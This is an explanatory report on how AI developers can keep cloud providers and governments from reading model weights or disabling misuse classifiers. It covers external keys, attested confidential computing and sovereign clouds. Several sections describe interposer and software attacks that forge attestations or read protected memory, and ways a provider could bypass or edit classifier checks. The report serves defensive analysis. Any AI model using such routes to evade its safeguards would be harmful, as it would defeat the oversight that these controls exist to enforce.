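Cloud providers usually protect a file with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. AWS compares this to an envelope that holds both the encrypted data and the encrypted key, and engineers call it envelope encryption. When an AI developer uploads its model weights, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The storage service asks the provider's key service for a new data key.
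2. The key service generates a random data key and encrypts a copy of it with the master key. It returns both the readable copy and the encrypted one.
3. The storage service encrypts the weights with the readable copy and then destroys that copy. It stores the encrypted copy next to the weights.
4. When a server needs the weights, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to the key service. If the request has permission, the key service decrypts the data key, and the storage service uses it to decrypt the weights.

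Write E(*k*, *x*) for *x* encrypted with the key *k*. If *W* is the weights, *D* the data key and *M* the master key, the provider stores

E(*D*, *W*) and E(*M*, *D*)

Anyone who can use the master key *M* can recover *D*, and then *W*. *M* normally stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. But a thief can recover *D* without extracting *M*, by sending E(*M*, *D*) to the key service in a request that it accepts.

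### Who can use the master key?

| Arrangement | Where the master key is | What decides whether a request succeeds | What the provider would need to read a stored file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider's key service | The provider's own rules | Nothing from the customer |
| Customer-managed | The provider's key service | The customer's policy, which the provider's software enforces | A way around its own software's check |
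| Dedicated hardware module | A module reserved for the customer, often in the provider's data center | The provider's software, then the module | A request that the module accepts |
| External key | A key manager outside the provider's control | The provider's software, then the external key manager | A request that the external key manager accepts |

The term "customer-managed" can be misleading. The customer decides who may use the key and can disable it, but the provider's software enforces these rules, as it does any other access rule in the cloud, so someone who controls that software could get around them.

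An AWS customer can generate its own key, upload a copy and delete that copy at any time. But until the customer deletes it, AWS's key service uses the imported key in the same way as any other.

Dedicated modules also differ in who manages them. With AWS's CloudHSM, the customer manages the modules, though they sit in AWS's data centers. Google's similarly named Cloud HSM was a fully managed service when Google Cloud (2021) described it, with Google administering the devices. The devices would not let anyone, including Google, extract a key, but they would still decrypt data for a caller that Google's software had authorized.

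*Key stores* says that AWS's key store options are equally secure and that nobody, including AWS employees, can use a customer's keys without permission. As with Nitro, that assurance covers the system AWS runs today but not any changes AWS might make to it.

### Google's external keys

Google's Cloud External Key Manager lets a customer keep a master key in a key manager outside Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud says that the key never leaves that system. Google adds an inner layer of encryption with a key of its own, so the stored data key becomes

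E(*X*, E(*M*, *D*))

where *X* is the external key and *M* is Google's. Reading the file requires both. Google's key service sends the encrypted data key to the external key manager, which removes the outer layer if the customer's policy allows it. Google then removes the inner layer.

Google Cloud's Key Access Justifications also lets customers require a reason for each request to use their keys. It has separate reason codes for a customer's own use of its data, automated maintenance, support tickets, outages, abuse reviews and legal demands. An AI developer could allow requests for its own use and refuse those made for abuse reviews or legal demands.

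According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, Google's key service can enforce the customer's policy, or, in some packages for customers with strict sovereignty requirements, the external key manager can enforce it exclusively. Only the second option puts the refusal outside Google's control. Key Access Justifications is limited to Assured Workloads, Google's product line for regulated customers.

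Customers still have to configure their key manager to refuse requests. The default policy in Thales' key manager allows requests from any client for any supported reason, according to the company's *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*. A customer that kept this default would automatically approve a request labeled as a legal demand.

### Who vouches for the reason?

Google generates the reason codes, and the external key manager has no independent way to check them. If Google's systems labeled a legal demand as the customer's own use, the key manager would presumably approve it. In 2021 Google said the arrangement came with an "integrity commitment" that the controls worked as described, but that commitment doesn't give the customer a way to detect a false reason.

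Some codes are also uninformative. Google may send "reason unspecified" because of a bug, or "reason not expected" when a service does not fully support the feature. Another code is used when an internal fault prevents Google from giving a more precise reason, so the request could be the customer's own access, an automated operation or access by Google's support staff. Google recommends allowing this code to avoid outages, so a customer that rejects it to keep strict control risks disrupting its own service.

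The external key manager gives the customer one record that Google does not write. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* shows that Google's logs record whether Google enforced the customer's policy and whether the request went to the external key manager. The customer can compare those logs with the key manager's record and could see an unexplained request even if its stated reason were false. This comparison is better evidence than two logs from the same provider.

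### AWS's external key store

AWS offers a similar product, the External Key Store. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS never contacts the customer's key manager directly. It sends each request to a proxy, a program the customer supplies and runs, and the proxy passes it on. AWS also encrypts the data key with its own key before the customer's key manager encrypts it, so reading a file again takes both keys.

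AWS's *Control access to your external key store* states that each request identifies the caller, the key, the operation and sometimes the AWS service involved. If the caller is another AWS service, the request may identify it only as "AWS Internal", according to AWS's proxy specification. AWS does not give a reason for its requests. The proxy can refuse a request based on the details it receives, but it does not have to check them.

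An AWS customer therefore cannot write a rule that refuses only legal demands. It can write a rule that accepts only certain requests, such as those from one server role through one storage service. It can also turn the proxy off, which AWS describes as "a kill switch you control". A developer that loads its weights only at planned times could leave the proxy off for the rest of the day.

Someone who controlled AWS's identity service could still make a request look as if it came from the developer's server. The external key lets the developer refuse requests itself, but the developer has to rely on information from AWS to decide which ones to refuse.

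An external key also leaves a gap when a file is encrypted. AWS's key service generates the data key and gives an unencrypted copy to the storage service, which is supposed to destroy it after use. If AWS changed the storage service to keep that copy, it could read the file later without the external key. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the weights on its own machines before uploading them.

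### A court order for stored weights

Suppose an AI developer stores its weights with Google, protected by an external key that the developer keeps in its own building. Its key manager refuses any request to use the key unless the stated reason is the developer's own use. Investigators then serve Google with a warrant for the weights.

Google can hand over the encrypted weights, the encrypted data key and perhaps its own inner key, but investigators can't read the file with these alone. Google said in 2021 that, without access to the external key, "we would only be able to produce ciphertext", meaning encrypted data. In the Guam case, by contrast, Microsoft held the keys.

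Google could ask the developer's key manager to unlock the data key, but the key manager would reject the request if Google gave the true reason. The request would also alert the developer to the demand, so a gag order might prevent Google from sending it.

Suppose the developer starts a server to answer users' questions. The server requests the weights, the key manager approves the request because the stated reason is allowed, and Google's systems decrypt the file. The weights are then in plaintext in the memory of a machine that Google owns. Key Access Justifications covers only the step from stored data to data in use, so the developer cannot use it to control what happens next. Refusing later requests would not remove the weights from memory.

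A popular model runs day and night on many servers, so the provider's data centers nearly always hold a readable copy in memory. An order to extract that copy would raise harder legal questions than an order for a stored file, but the external key would not prevent the extraction. Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is in use.

External keys are therefore most useful for files that the provider's machines rarely need to read. These might include backups, retired models, saved copies from a training run and old records of users' prompts.

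### What European regulators concluded

European data-protection authorities have made the same distinction between storage and processing. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, then considered which technical measures could make such transfers lawful.

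For backups and other storage, EDPB (2021) accepted encryption as an effective measure under several conditions:

- The customer encrypts the data strongly before sending it.
- The encryption can withstand the foreign government's resources for as long as the data must stay confidential.
- The software works correctly and has no known vulnerabilities.
- Only the customer controls the keys, or a party it trusts in the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent protection.

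Google's and AWS's external keys do not seem to meet the first condition by themselves when the provider's storage service does the encrypting, because the data reaches the provider in readable form, even if only briefly. The EDPB also warned that an American company's duties under section 702 might extend to encryption keys it holds.

For cloud services that need readable data, however, the board was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to protect the data if the foreign government's powers go too far and apply to the transfer in practice. It said new technology might change this.

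In November 2025 privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, took a similar position on ready-made software services such as Microsoft 365. According to Interoperable Europe's *Swiss Government Agencies Transition to Open Source Cloud Solutions* (2026), privatim concluded that public bodies may put sensitive personal data in international services of this kind only if they encrypt it themselves and the provider has no access to the key. Techzine's *Switzerland no longer wants American cloud in the public sector* points out that such services have to decrypt data in memory to index files, scan them for malware or let people edit them together.

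The Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch argues that the resolution amounts to a ban on these services for sensitive data, and that only the legislature should impose one. It also objects that privatim did not compare the risk of foreign access with the weaknesses of realistic alternatives. This is a fair criticism of the policy, since a small public office might protect its own servers badly. But it doesn't affect the technical point that the provider can reach data it has to process unencrypted.

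These rules concern personal data, and most AI developers' weights raise different legal questions. But the technical reasoning applies to weights as well.

### What an external key costs

AWS says that external key stores "are not recommended" unless a customer has a fixed requirement to keep its keys elsewhere. Its main concern is reliability. AWS promises 99.999% availability for its standard key service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no such promise for external keys. If a developer's own key manager worked 99.9% of the time, it would be down for almost nine hours a year.

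If the key manager stops responding, servers that already have their data keys can keep working for a while, but the customer may be unable to start virtual machines, open stored files or connect to databases that depend on its keys. An AWS product manager described the arrangement as "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path".

Distance is a problem too. AWS's key service times out if it gets no answer within 250 milliseconds, and a new connection can take three round trips over the network. At 80 milliseconds each, those trips would use 240 of the 250. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less, which makes it difficult to keep the key on another continent, beyond the reach of the provider's home government.

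AWS says external keys can handle only a low rate of requests, so they work for encrypting disks but not for high-volume file storage or data analysis. The limit should be manageable for a model's weights, which are usually a modest number of large files that servers load occasionally, but it would be a bigger problem for millions of separately encrypted prompts.

Both companies support external keys in many services, including file storage and virtual machine disks, and Google also supports them in Vertex AI. Support for Key Access Justifications is less complete, and Google makes no guarantees about the reasons it gives for services that have not finished adopting the feature. Google Cloud says external keys are its most expensive form of key protection. If the customer loses the key, neither provider can recover the data.

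Some AWS customers without a legal requirement for external keys asked for them anyway. AWS says they all settled for keys in its cloud once they understood the operating costs. That is probably the right choice for most companies. An AI developer could reasonably decide otherwise for a few files that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Deletion, shutdown and orders to the key holder

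An external key does not stop a provider from routing requests around a misuse classifier, deleting the encrypted file, suspending the account or switching off the servers. It can also make a shutdown worse. AWS adds its own layer of encryption, so a customer cannot decrypt the data outside AWS, even with the external key and a copy of the encrypted file. Google's system has the same limitation. A developer that fears losing its account needs another copy of its weights elsewhere, encrypted independently of the provider.

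A government can also send its order to whoever controls the external key. AWS lets customers run the key manager in another company's cloud, and Google lets a partner manage it for them. A developer that rented its key manager from a second American hyperscaler would still have both its cloud and its key manager under US law. A European partner would put the key under a different government, whose orders the partner might have to obey.

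If an American developer holds the key itself, a US court may be able to order the developer to decrypt the weights. The external key still helps because investigators cannot get the stored file through the provider alone, so the developer would learn of the demand and could contest it. Splitting the key among several holders could make it harder for any one government to obtain, but the developer would then need enough holders to cooperate whenever it loaded its model.

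## Can attested hardware keep the provider from reading or altering safeguards?

An external key does not protect weights in memory while the model is running. Confidential computing addresses this gap with hardware that encrypts or isolates a program's memory while the program runs. The hardware can also provide attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. A developer can check that statement before unlocking its weights and refuse any machine that lacks its misuse classifier.

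Attested hardware makes theft and tampering harder for hackers and for most of a provider's employees. It is much weaker against a provider willing to tamper with its own servers. Researchers have repeatedly defeated it with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### Processors that hide memory from their operator

On a typical server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. Two processor features, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, prevent this by encrypting each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets.

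Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from rearranging or overwriting memory, so AMD's and Intel's designs also control what can change it. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and a small security processor sets up the table when the server starts. In Intel's design, trusted firmware called the TDX module does a similar job. AWS's Nitro has the same goal but relies on AWS's own cards and hypervisor to keep operators out.

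Large AI models do most of their computation on separate accelerator chips, which need protection too. The H100 was the first NVIDIA accelerator to support *confidential computing*. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypts data on its way to and from the main processor, but not the data in its own memory or on the direct links between H100s. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added both protections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a model's weights then stay protected on the processor, in the accelerators' memory and on the links between them. Protecting the links matters because the largest models run across many chips at once.

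Each NVIDIA chip can also prove its identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a secret that NVIDIA fuses into the chip. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. A customer who trusts the root certificate can check that a signed statement came from a genuine chip with particular firmware.

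### Releasing the key only to approved software

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes in detail how an AI developer could use this hardware. The paper is mainly about secrecy, but the same mechanism can protect a misuse classifier.

Suppose that a developer stores its encrypted weights in a rented cloud and keeps the key on its own key server elsewhere. Starting the model would go roughly as follows:

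1. The developer builds a software image that contains the program that loads the model, the classifier and the rules that make every request pass through it. It computes the image's measurement, a short fingerprint of the software, and puts that on an approved list.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine from the image. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. The protected machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
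4. The protected machine sends this statement to the developer's key server.
5. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement is on the approved list.
6. If both checks succeed, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The provider carries the message but cannot read it, because only the protected machine has the private key.
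7. The protected machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and starts to answer requests.

The measurement is a cryptographic hash. If *S* is the complete software image and *H* is the hash function, the measurement is

*m* = *H*(*S*)

The key server releases the key only if the signature is valid and *m* is on the approved list. If someone at the provider removes the classifier, the new image *S*′ has a different measurement, *m*′ = *H*(*S*′), which is not on the list, so the key server withholds the key. Finding another image that matched an approved 384-bit measurement would take about 2³⁸⁴ random attempts, which is not feasible.

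The provider can therefore either run the model with its classifier or keep a file it can't read. This protects the classifier from tampering and keeps the weights secret. It would also prevent a provider from switching off the classifier for a few chosen accounts.

The external keys that AWS and Google offer do not by themselves keep the provider from reading or altering safeguards, because they depend on the provider's own description of each request. With attestation, the evidence comes from the hardware.

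### What the measurement has to cover

A launch measurement covers only the software that the hardware measures when the machine starts, so the developer has to verify anything else separately. A classifier is often a large model itself, and the machine may load it from a separate file after starting. In that case, the measured program has to check the file's hash before using it. If the classifier runs on another machine, the program has to require an attestation from that machine too.

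Settings are easy to miss. In Anthropic's accident with its contractors, one internal setting turned off the biological weapons classifiers for almost a year. If a program reads such a setting after it starts, changing the setting does not change the measurement, so the key server would keep releasing the key. The developer could build the setting into the image or have the program accept only settings the developer has signed. The list of users exempt from the classifier needs the same protection.

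Researchers have built systems that extend attestation to these later steps. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that signs an AI agent's policy together with the user's request and the rules used to derive that policy, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a program that attaches a new attestation to each answer. The attestation includes a hash of the question and the answer, so the user can verify that a publicly known guardrail handled that exchange, while the agent stays private.

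This kind of evidence shows that a safeguard ran, not that it made the right decision. A user who tricks a weak classifier will still get a valid attestation.

A developer could also use attestation to show that a model passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the developer and the auditor each check which software a protected machine is running. The developer then sends the machine encrypted weights and the auditor sends it encrypted tests, so neither has to share its secrets with the other.

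### What Anthropic and Pattern Labs asked of providers

A developer cannot build all this alone in a rented data center. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out several guarantees that the cloud provider would have to make:

- Hardware isolates the running program from the operating system and hypervisor, and disables tools that could inspect it.
- The hardware measures software correctly, and nobody leaks the private keys behind its signatures.
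- The system can restrict decryption to the protected environment.
- The provider limits its operators' access. Ideally this includes the control plane, through which they could shut down, duplicate or reconfigure machines.

The paper treats the last guarantee as optional. It says AWS, Google Cloud and Azure had made some of these guarantees by 2025, and cites Nitro as an example of restricted operator access.

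The accelerator must also be inside the protected boundary. The paper's preferred option is a chip that can decrypt data and attest to its own state. A developer can instead connect an ordinary accelerator to a protected virtual machine, but data then travels between them unencrypted, and the paper describes this setup as "not airtight".

The location of the key server matters just as much. The provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but the paper says the provider "essentially has access to it" and could bypass the policy. A key server on the developer's machines avoids that problem, though the developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. A third option is to generate and keep the key inside the protected environment, which the paper says RAND's two highest security levels effectively require.

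Someone also has to check that the approved software is safe. If the provider builds the software, it could add a function that leaks the weights. If the developer builds it, the provider might worry that the software leaks customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest opening the source code to everyone involved and making the build reproducible, so that each party can build the software and get an identical file.

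Protecting the weights does not require hiding users' prompts from the provider. The paper treats these as separate goals, and a system can meet either or both, which gives a developer some room to compromise. For instance, AWS keeps some Bedrock prompts to look for abuse, and it could still do so if it could not read the model's weights.

### What the clouds supported by late 2026

Developers could rent some of the necessary hardware, but the main services for using AI models did not offer customers attested protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Amazon Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered it for answering requests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a system. The paper attributes this to a lack of integration, since the hardware is already in production. It estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or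 three years.

Anthropic could be using some of these protections without saying so. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

Support is less clear on the hyperscalers' own AI chips, which Anthropic also uses. AWS says none of its operators can access data that customers send to an accelerator, which would include its Trainium chips. It describes attestation for virtual machines and for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments inside those machines, but not for the accelerator itself. So a developer could probably attest the software that controls a Trainium chip, while relying on AWS's word about the chip itself.

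In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that it said ran Gemini on Google's TPU chips inside a protected environment. This suggests that TPUs can be part of such a system, but Google built the service for its own features, and it did not by itself give other developers a way to protect their weights. When Google built a comparable platform for Apple, it used NVIDIA's chips.

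On a Google server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA accelerators, Google owns the machine but does not hold Intel's or NVIDIA's signing keys. But if a provider makes its own chips, signs their attestations and runs the data center, the customer has to trust that one company for all three. The attestation still helps against a rogue employee, but it is weak evidence about the company itself.

### Apple's private cloud on Google's machines

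Apple runs the most ambitious public system of this kind. It launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, using servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the system keeps no user data after answering a request, gives no one privileged access while it runs, and prevents anyone from targeting a particular user.

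A user's device checks the server before sending it a request. Converge Digest says each server presents an attestation, which the device can compare with a public log of approved software. Apple's security guide, quoted by ConductAtlas, requires Apple to publish the software images and log every version it releases to the servers. Outside researchers can then examine what the servers are supposed to run.

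This makes a secret change much harder. If Google loaded a modified image, the image's measurement would not match the log, and devices should refuse to send it data. If a government ordered Apple to approve a weakened image, Apple would have to add it to the log, where researchers might notice it. Apple could presumably avoid the log only by also changing the software on users' devices.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the hardware on Google's side, which combines Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the protected virtual machines.

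Apple adds other protections to confidential computing. It keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system, which should make it harder to slip in a tampered machine. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent vendors, so an outside attacker could not defeat this check with a flaw in Intel's attestation alone. The requirement might protect less against Google if one of the two attestations relies on Google's own Titan chip.

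Private Cloud Compute protects users' data rather than a developer's weights, but a developer could use much the same design to protect both. Apple also had the unusual advantages of controlling the software on the devices that do the checking and being a large enough customer that Google helped build a platform to its requirements. Even so, Apple said in June that the Google version would get its full protections only gradually during a summer preview.

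### Cheap physical attacks

Confidential computing encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the server's memory modules. In four recent attacks, researchers exploited weaknesses in that encryption by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, whose interposers cost between $50 and $1,000. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the approach to DDR5, the type in newer servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) then presented a DDR5 device that interferes with memory instead of just observing it. SGX, in the table, is an older Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

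| Attack | Made public | Access the attacker needs | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | The server's hardware and software | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | The server's hardware and software | Up to $1,000 | An attestation key for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | The server's hardware and software | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside a virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP |
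| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit to the hardware, then control of the software | $159 | On Intel TDX, protected memory and the ability to forge attestations; it also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

The weaknesses come partly from Intel's decision to use weaker encryption so it could protect more memory. Its earlier, stronger method protected at most 512 megabytes. The newer one protects up to a terabyte, but it always encrypts the same data at the same location in the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values. The newer designs also do not check that the data in memory is the latest version. DDRop exploits this by dropping some updates to memory, so the processor works with old data.

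The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop let researchers read another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode. Forging an attestation for the attacker's own machine worked in both that mode and the stricter one.

A forged attestation may be the bigger threat to an AI developer. TEE.fail took an Intel key from a fully updated machine and used it to sign attestations for machines with no protection. It also presented one computer's NVIDIA attestation as another's. A key server that accepted such attestations would send the attacker the key to the weights. A provider with thousands of servers would need to defeat the protection on only one.

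Nobody seems to have used these attacks outside a laboratory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of real attacks with TEE.fail. But outsiders would find it hard to detect a provider's attack on its own machines, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### "Out of scope"

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 Battering RAM attack by saying their products were not designed to stop physical tampering. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

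This position makes sense for many customers. If a bank trusts its cloud provider but worries about other customers and remote hackers, locked doors and guards can deal with the physical threat. Chuang and colleagues put it more bluntly, advising users to make sure they trust their cloud.

But a developer that wants protection from its provider can't take that advice. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the hypervisor, so it already has the access these attacks need. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-center insiders, supply-chain tampering and access compelled by law enforcement or governments as possible routes. An order forcing a provider to let officials attach a device would raise many of the same legal questions as the 2016 order to Apple.

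Physical attacks also affect what security level a developer can claim for its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND expects confidential computing hardware to protect against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. Intel's and AMD's server processors do not seem to meet that condition, since both companies exclude such attacks from their threat models.

A developer can reduce the risk by approving individual chips as well as software. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing have begun to accept only processors in known, secure locations. This would stop someone who buys a used server, extracts its key and poses as a cloud provider. It would do little against the real provider, because every approved chip would be in that provider's building.

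A separate problem is that attestation shows which software a machine is running but not where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert some attested connections to a compromised machine without the user knowing. They tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

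Chip makers can make their chips harder to tamper with. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is doing this for its Versal chips. Those are programmable chips, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP, so the change does not help a developer who rents cloud servers.

### Attacks through software

Some attacks do not require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP by a malicious host, the role a provider would have. The host can misdirect traffic inside the server to prevent AMD's security processor from setting up critical protections. It can then read and change protected memory, or forge attestations.

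Two other attacks leak data through the processor's caches, which hold recently used data. *SKYFALL*, from November 2026, lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. Intel's *TDXRay* announcement (2026) describes research in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from protected machines on Intel processors. Intel says programmers can prevent the leak by following its guidance for software that runs inside protected machines.

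Chip makers can usually fix software flaws more easily than physical ones. In 2025 Google's engineers spent five months examining two features of Intel's TDX module. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*, and Intel fixed all five. In August 2026 Intel (2026) announced updates for another group of flaws in the TDX module, which it rated high severity.

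These reviews are a good sign, since a hyperscaler is helping to strengthen a barrier against its own operators. They also show how often serious flaws turn up. A developer's key server should therefore refuse machines with outdated firmware, but this check can't protect against unreported flaws.

### Who can still get around the safeguard

Confidential computing gives some of the provider's authority to other parties, most importantly the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each decide which chips count as genuine, and a key server accepts an attestation because it trusts their certificates. Anyone who controlled the signing keys behind those certificates could forge a convincing attestation.

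A malicious update from the chip maker could also weaken the isolation, because the chip maker's updates run beneath the protected software. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Unmitigated Risk notes that this flaw could let an attacker load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP. AMD's management would not have needed the flaw, because it could have a malicious update signed with AMD's own key.

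This is still an improvement in one respect, because secretly defeating hardware that worked as intended would generally take both the chip maker and the cloud provider. Google, for example, runs its own data centers but cannot sign firmware as Intel. But Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, like the three largest cloud providers, so the US government could try to compel a chip maker and a provider together. Courts have not settled whether it could force a chip maker to sign a weakened update.

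Anyone who can edit the approved list has even more direct control, because they can add the measurement of an image without a classifier. The key server would then release the key to that image, even though every attestation was truthful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that anyone who can edit a decryption policy can in effect decrypt the weights. The developer therefore needs to guard the list at least as carefully as the weights and keep it outside the provider's key service.

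Editors of the list of approved measurements also have to remove old entries. If an approved image has a flaw and its entry stays on the list after the developer releases a corrected version, an attacker could start the old image, exploit the flaw and get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The people who build the image have power similar to the editors', since if they add a back door before the developer approves the image, it will still have an approved measurement.

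### Copied weights and stopped machines

Attestation controls when a machine gets the key, so it cannot recall weights that someone has already copied from a training run, a backup or an older server. Removing a measurement from the list also would not immediately stop a machine that already has the key, unless the developer designed the software to check in regularly and shut down if refused.

A developer therefore has to protect the weights before they reach the attested system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside protected hardware or destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the model is ready. Their paper does not cover how to train inside protected hardware, which is a much larger job than running a finished model. Destroying the copies is simpler, but the developer cannot easily prove that none survived on a machine it rents.

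Attestation also cannot keep a service running, since the provider can still switch off the servers or block their connection to the key server. As with an external key, no new machine can load the model while the key server is down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default for especially risky models. This makes theft harder, but someone has to bring the key server back online before a crashed server can restart.

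## Can authority be divided so that no provider or government holds all of it?

External keys and attested hardware limit what a cloud provider can do with its own machines. Customers can also have someone else run the machines, or divide control among several companies and countries. Microsoft tried this in Germany a decade ago, and several European "sovereign clouds" are trying it now. These arrangements can make it much harder for a foreign government to read a customer's data, but they do less to prevent a software supplier from changing the system. Dividing control also often gives more people the power to shut the system down.

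### Microsoft's German data trustee

In November 2015 Microsoft said it would sell its cloud services from two German data centers where another company, the data trustee, would control access to customer data. The trustee was T-Systems, which Deutsche Telekom (2015) described as its unit for corporate customers. Cherry (2015) explains in *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns* that Microsoft would build, pay for and operate the centers, but T-Systems would deal with governments' requests for data.

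Microsoft's engineers had no standing permission to reach customer data. According to Microsoft, an engineer who needed access went through these steps:

1. The engineer gave a reason connected with running the service, such as a support case.
2. T-Systems decided whether to grant access, to which part of the system, and for how long.
3. T-Systems watched the engineer work.
4. The permission expired automatically, and a log of the process went to a place that Microsoft could not reach.

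T-Systems also approved and escorted visits to the buildings. An outside company had to approve each new security certificate, so Microsoft could not get at data just by issuing itself one. These controls were stronger than Customer Lockbox, in which Microsoft both requests access and enforces the customer's answer.

If a US court had ordered Microsoft to produce a customer's file, Microsoft could have replied that it had no way to get it. Cherry noted in 2015 that no American or European court had tested the model, and apparently none ever did. The US government might also have pressured the trustee's owner, since Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, one of the largest American phone companies.

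The trustee gave weaker protection against changes to the system, because Microsoft still wrote the software. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* raised the possibility that a foreign government could make Microsoft add a back door. T-Systems' staff could watch an engineer's session, but might have been no better than the Defense Department's digital escorts at recognizing a harmful command.

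### Why the trustee cloud ended

Microsoft kept the power to stop the service, and eventually used it. In August 2018 it stopped accepting new customers and adding new features to the German cloud. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* says the company announced in September 2020 that the cloud would close on October 29, 2021. Customers had more than a year to move, which a sudden suspension would not have given them. But T-Systems controlled only access to the data, so it could not keep the service running alone.

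Microsoft said that customers' needs had changed and that the cloud's isolation limited its "flexibility and consistency". Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* gives more concrete reasons. Existing Azure customers had to set up and manage a separate organization account, new features arrived late, and the service cost more. The newspaper Handelsblatt, as quoted by Nextcloud, reported that the price was 25% higher, servers failed regularly, and system updates were often impossible. Its sources said Microsoft had lost more than €100 million.

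Nextcloud sells a competing product and had reason to quote the harshest account, but according to all three accounts, isolation made the service worse. Nextcloud also wondered, without offering evidence, whether the new CLOUD Act made Microsoft less willing to resist the US government. If anything, the act gave German customers more reason to want a trustee.

### Three sovereign clouds

"Sovereign cloud" is a loose marketing term for a cloud that is supposed to stay under the control of a particular country or the European Union. Three current examples divide ownership and technology differently.

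Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the cloud has its own identity service, billing and domain-name servers, and that a new German company with three subsidiaries runs it. AWS promises in its contract that employees outside the EU have no technical means to access customers' content.

The two French examples follow SecNumCloud, a security standard from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* says the standard limits a non-EU company to 24% of a provider's shares or votes, and all non-EU companies together to 39%. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the French prime minister made the standard mandatory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds.

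S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales, runs Google's technology and has obtained the qualification. Clapaud (2026) reports in *Le cloud Bleu est là* that Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology, became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services.

| | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon, through a German company | Thales, with a minority stake for Google | Capgemini and Orange, half each |
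| Staff who run it | EU residents working for Amazon | S3NS employees | Bleu employees |
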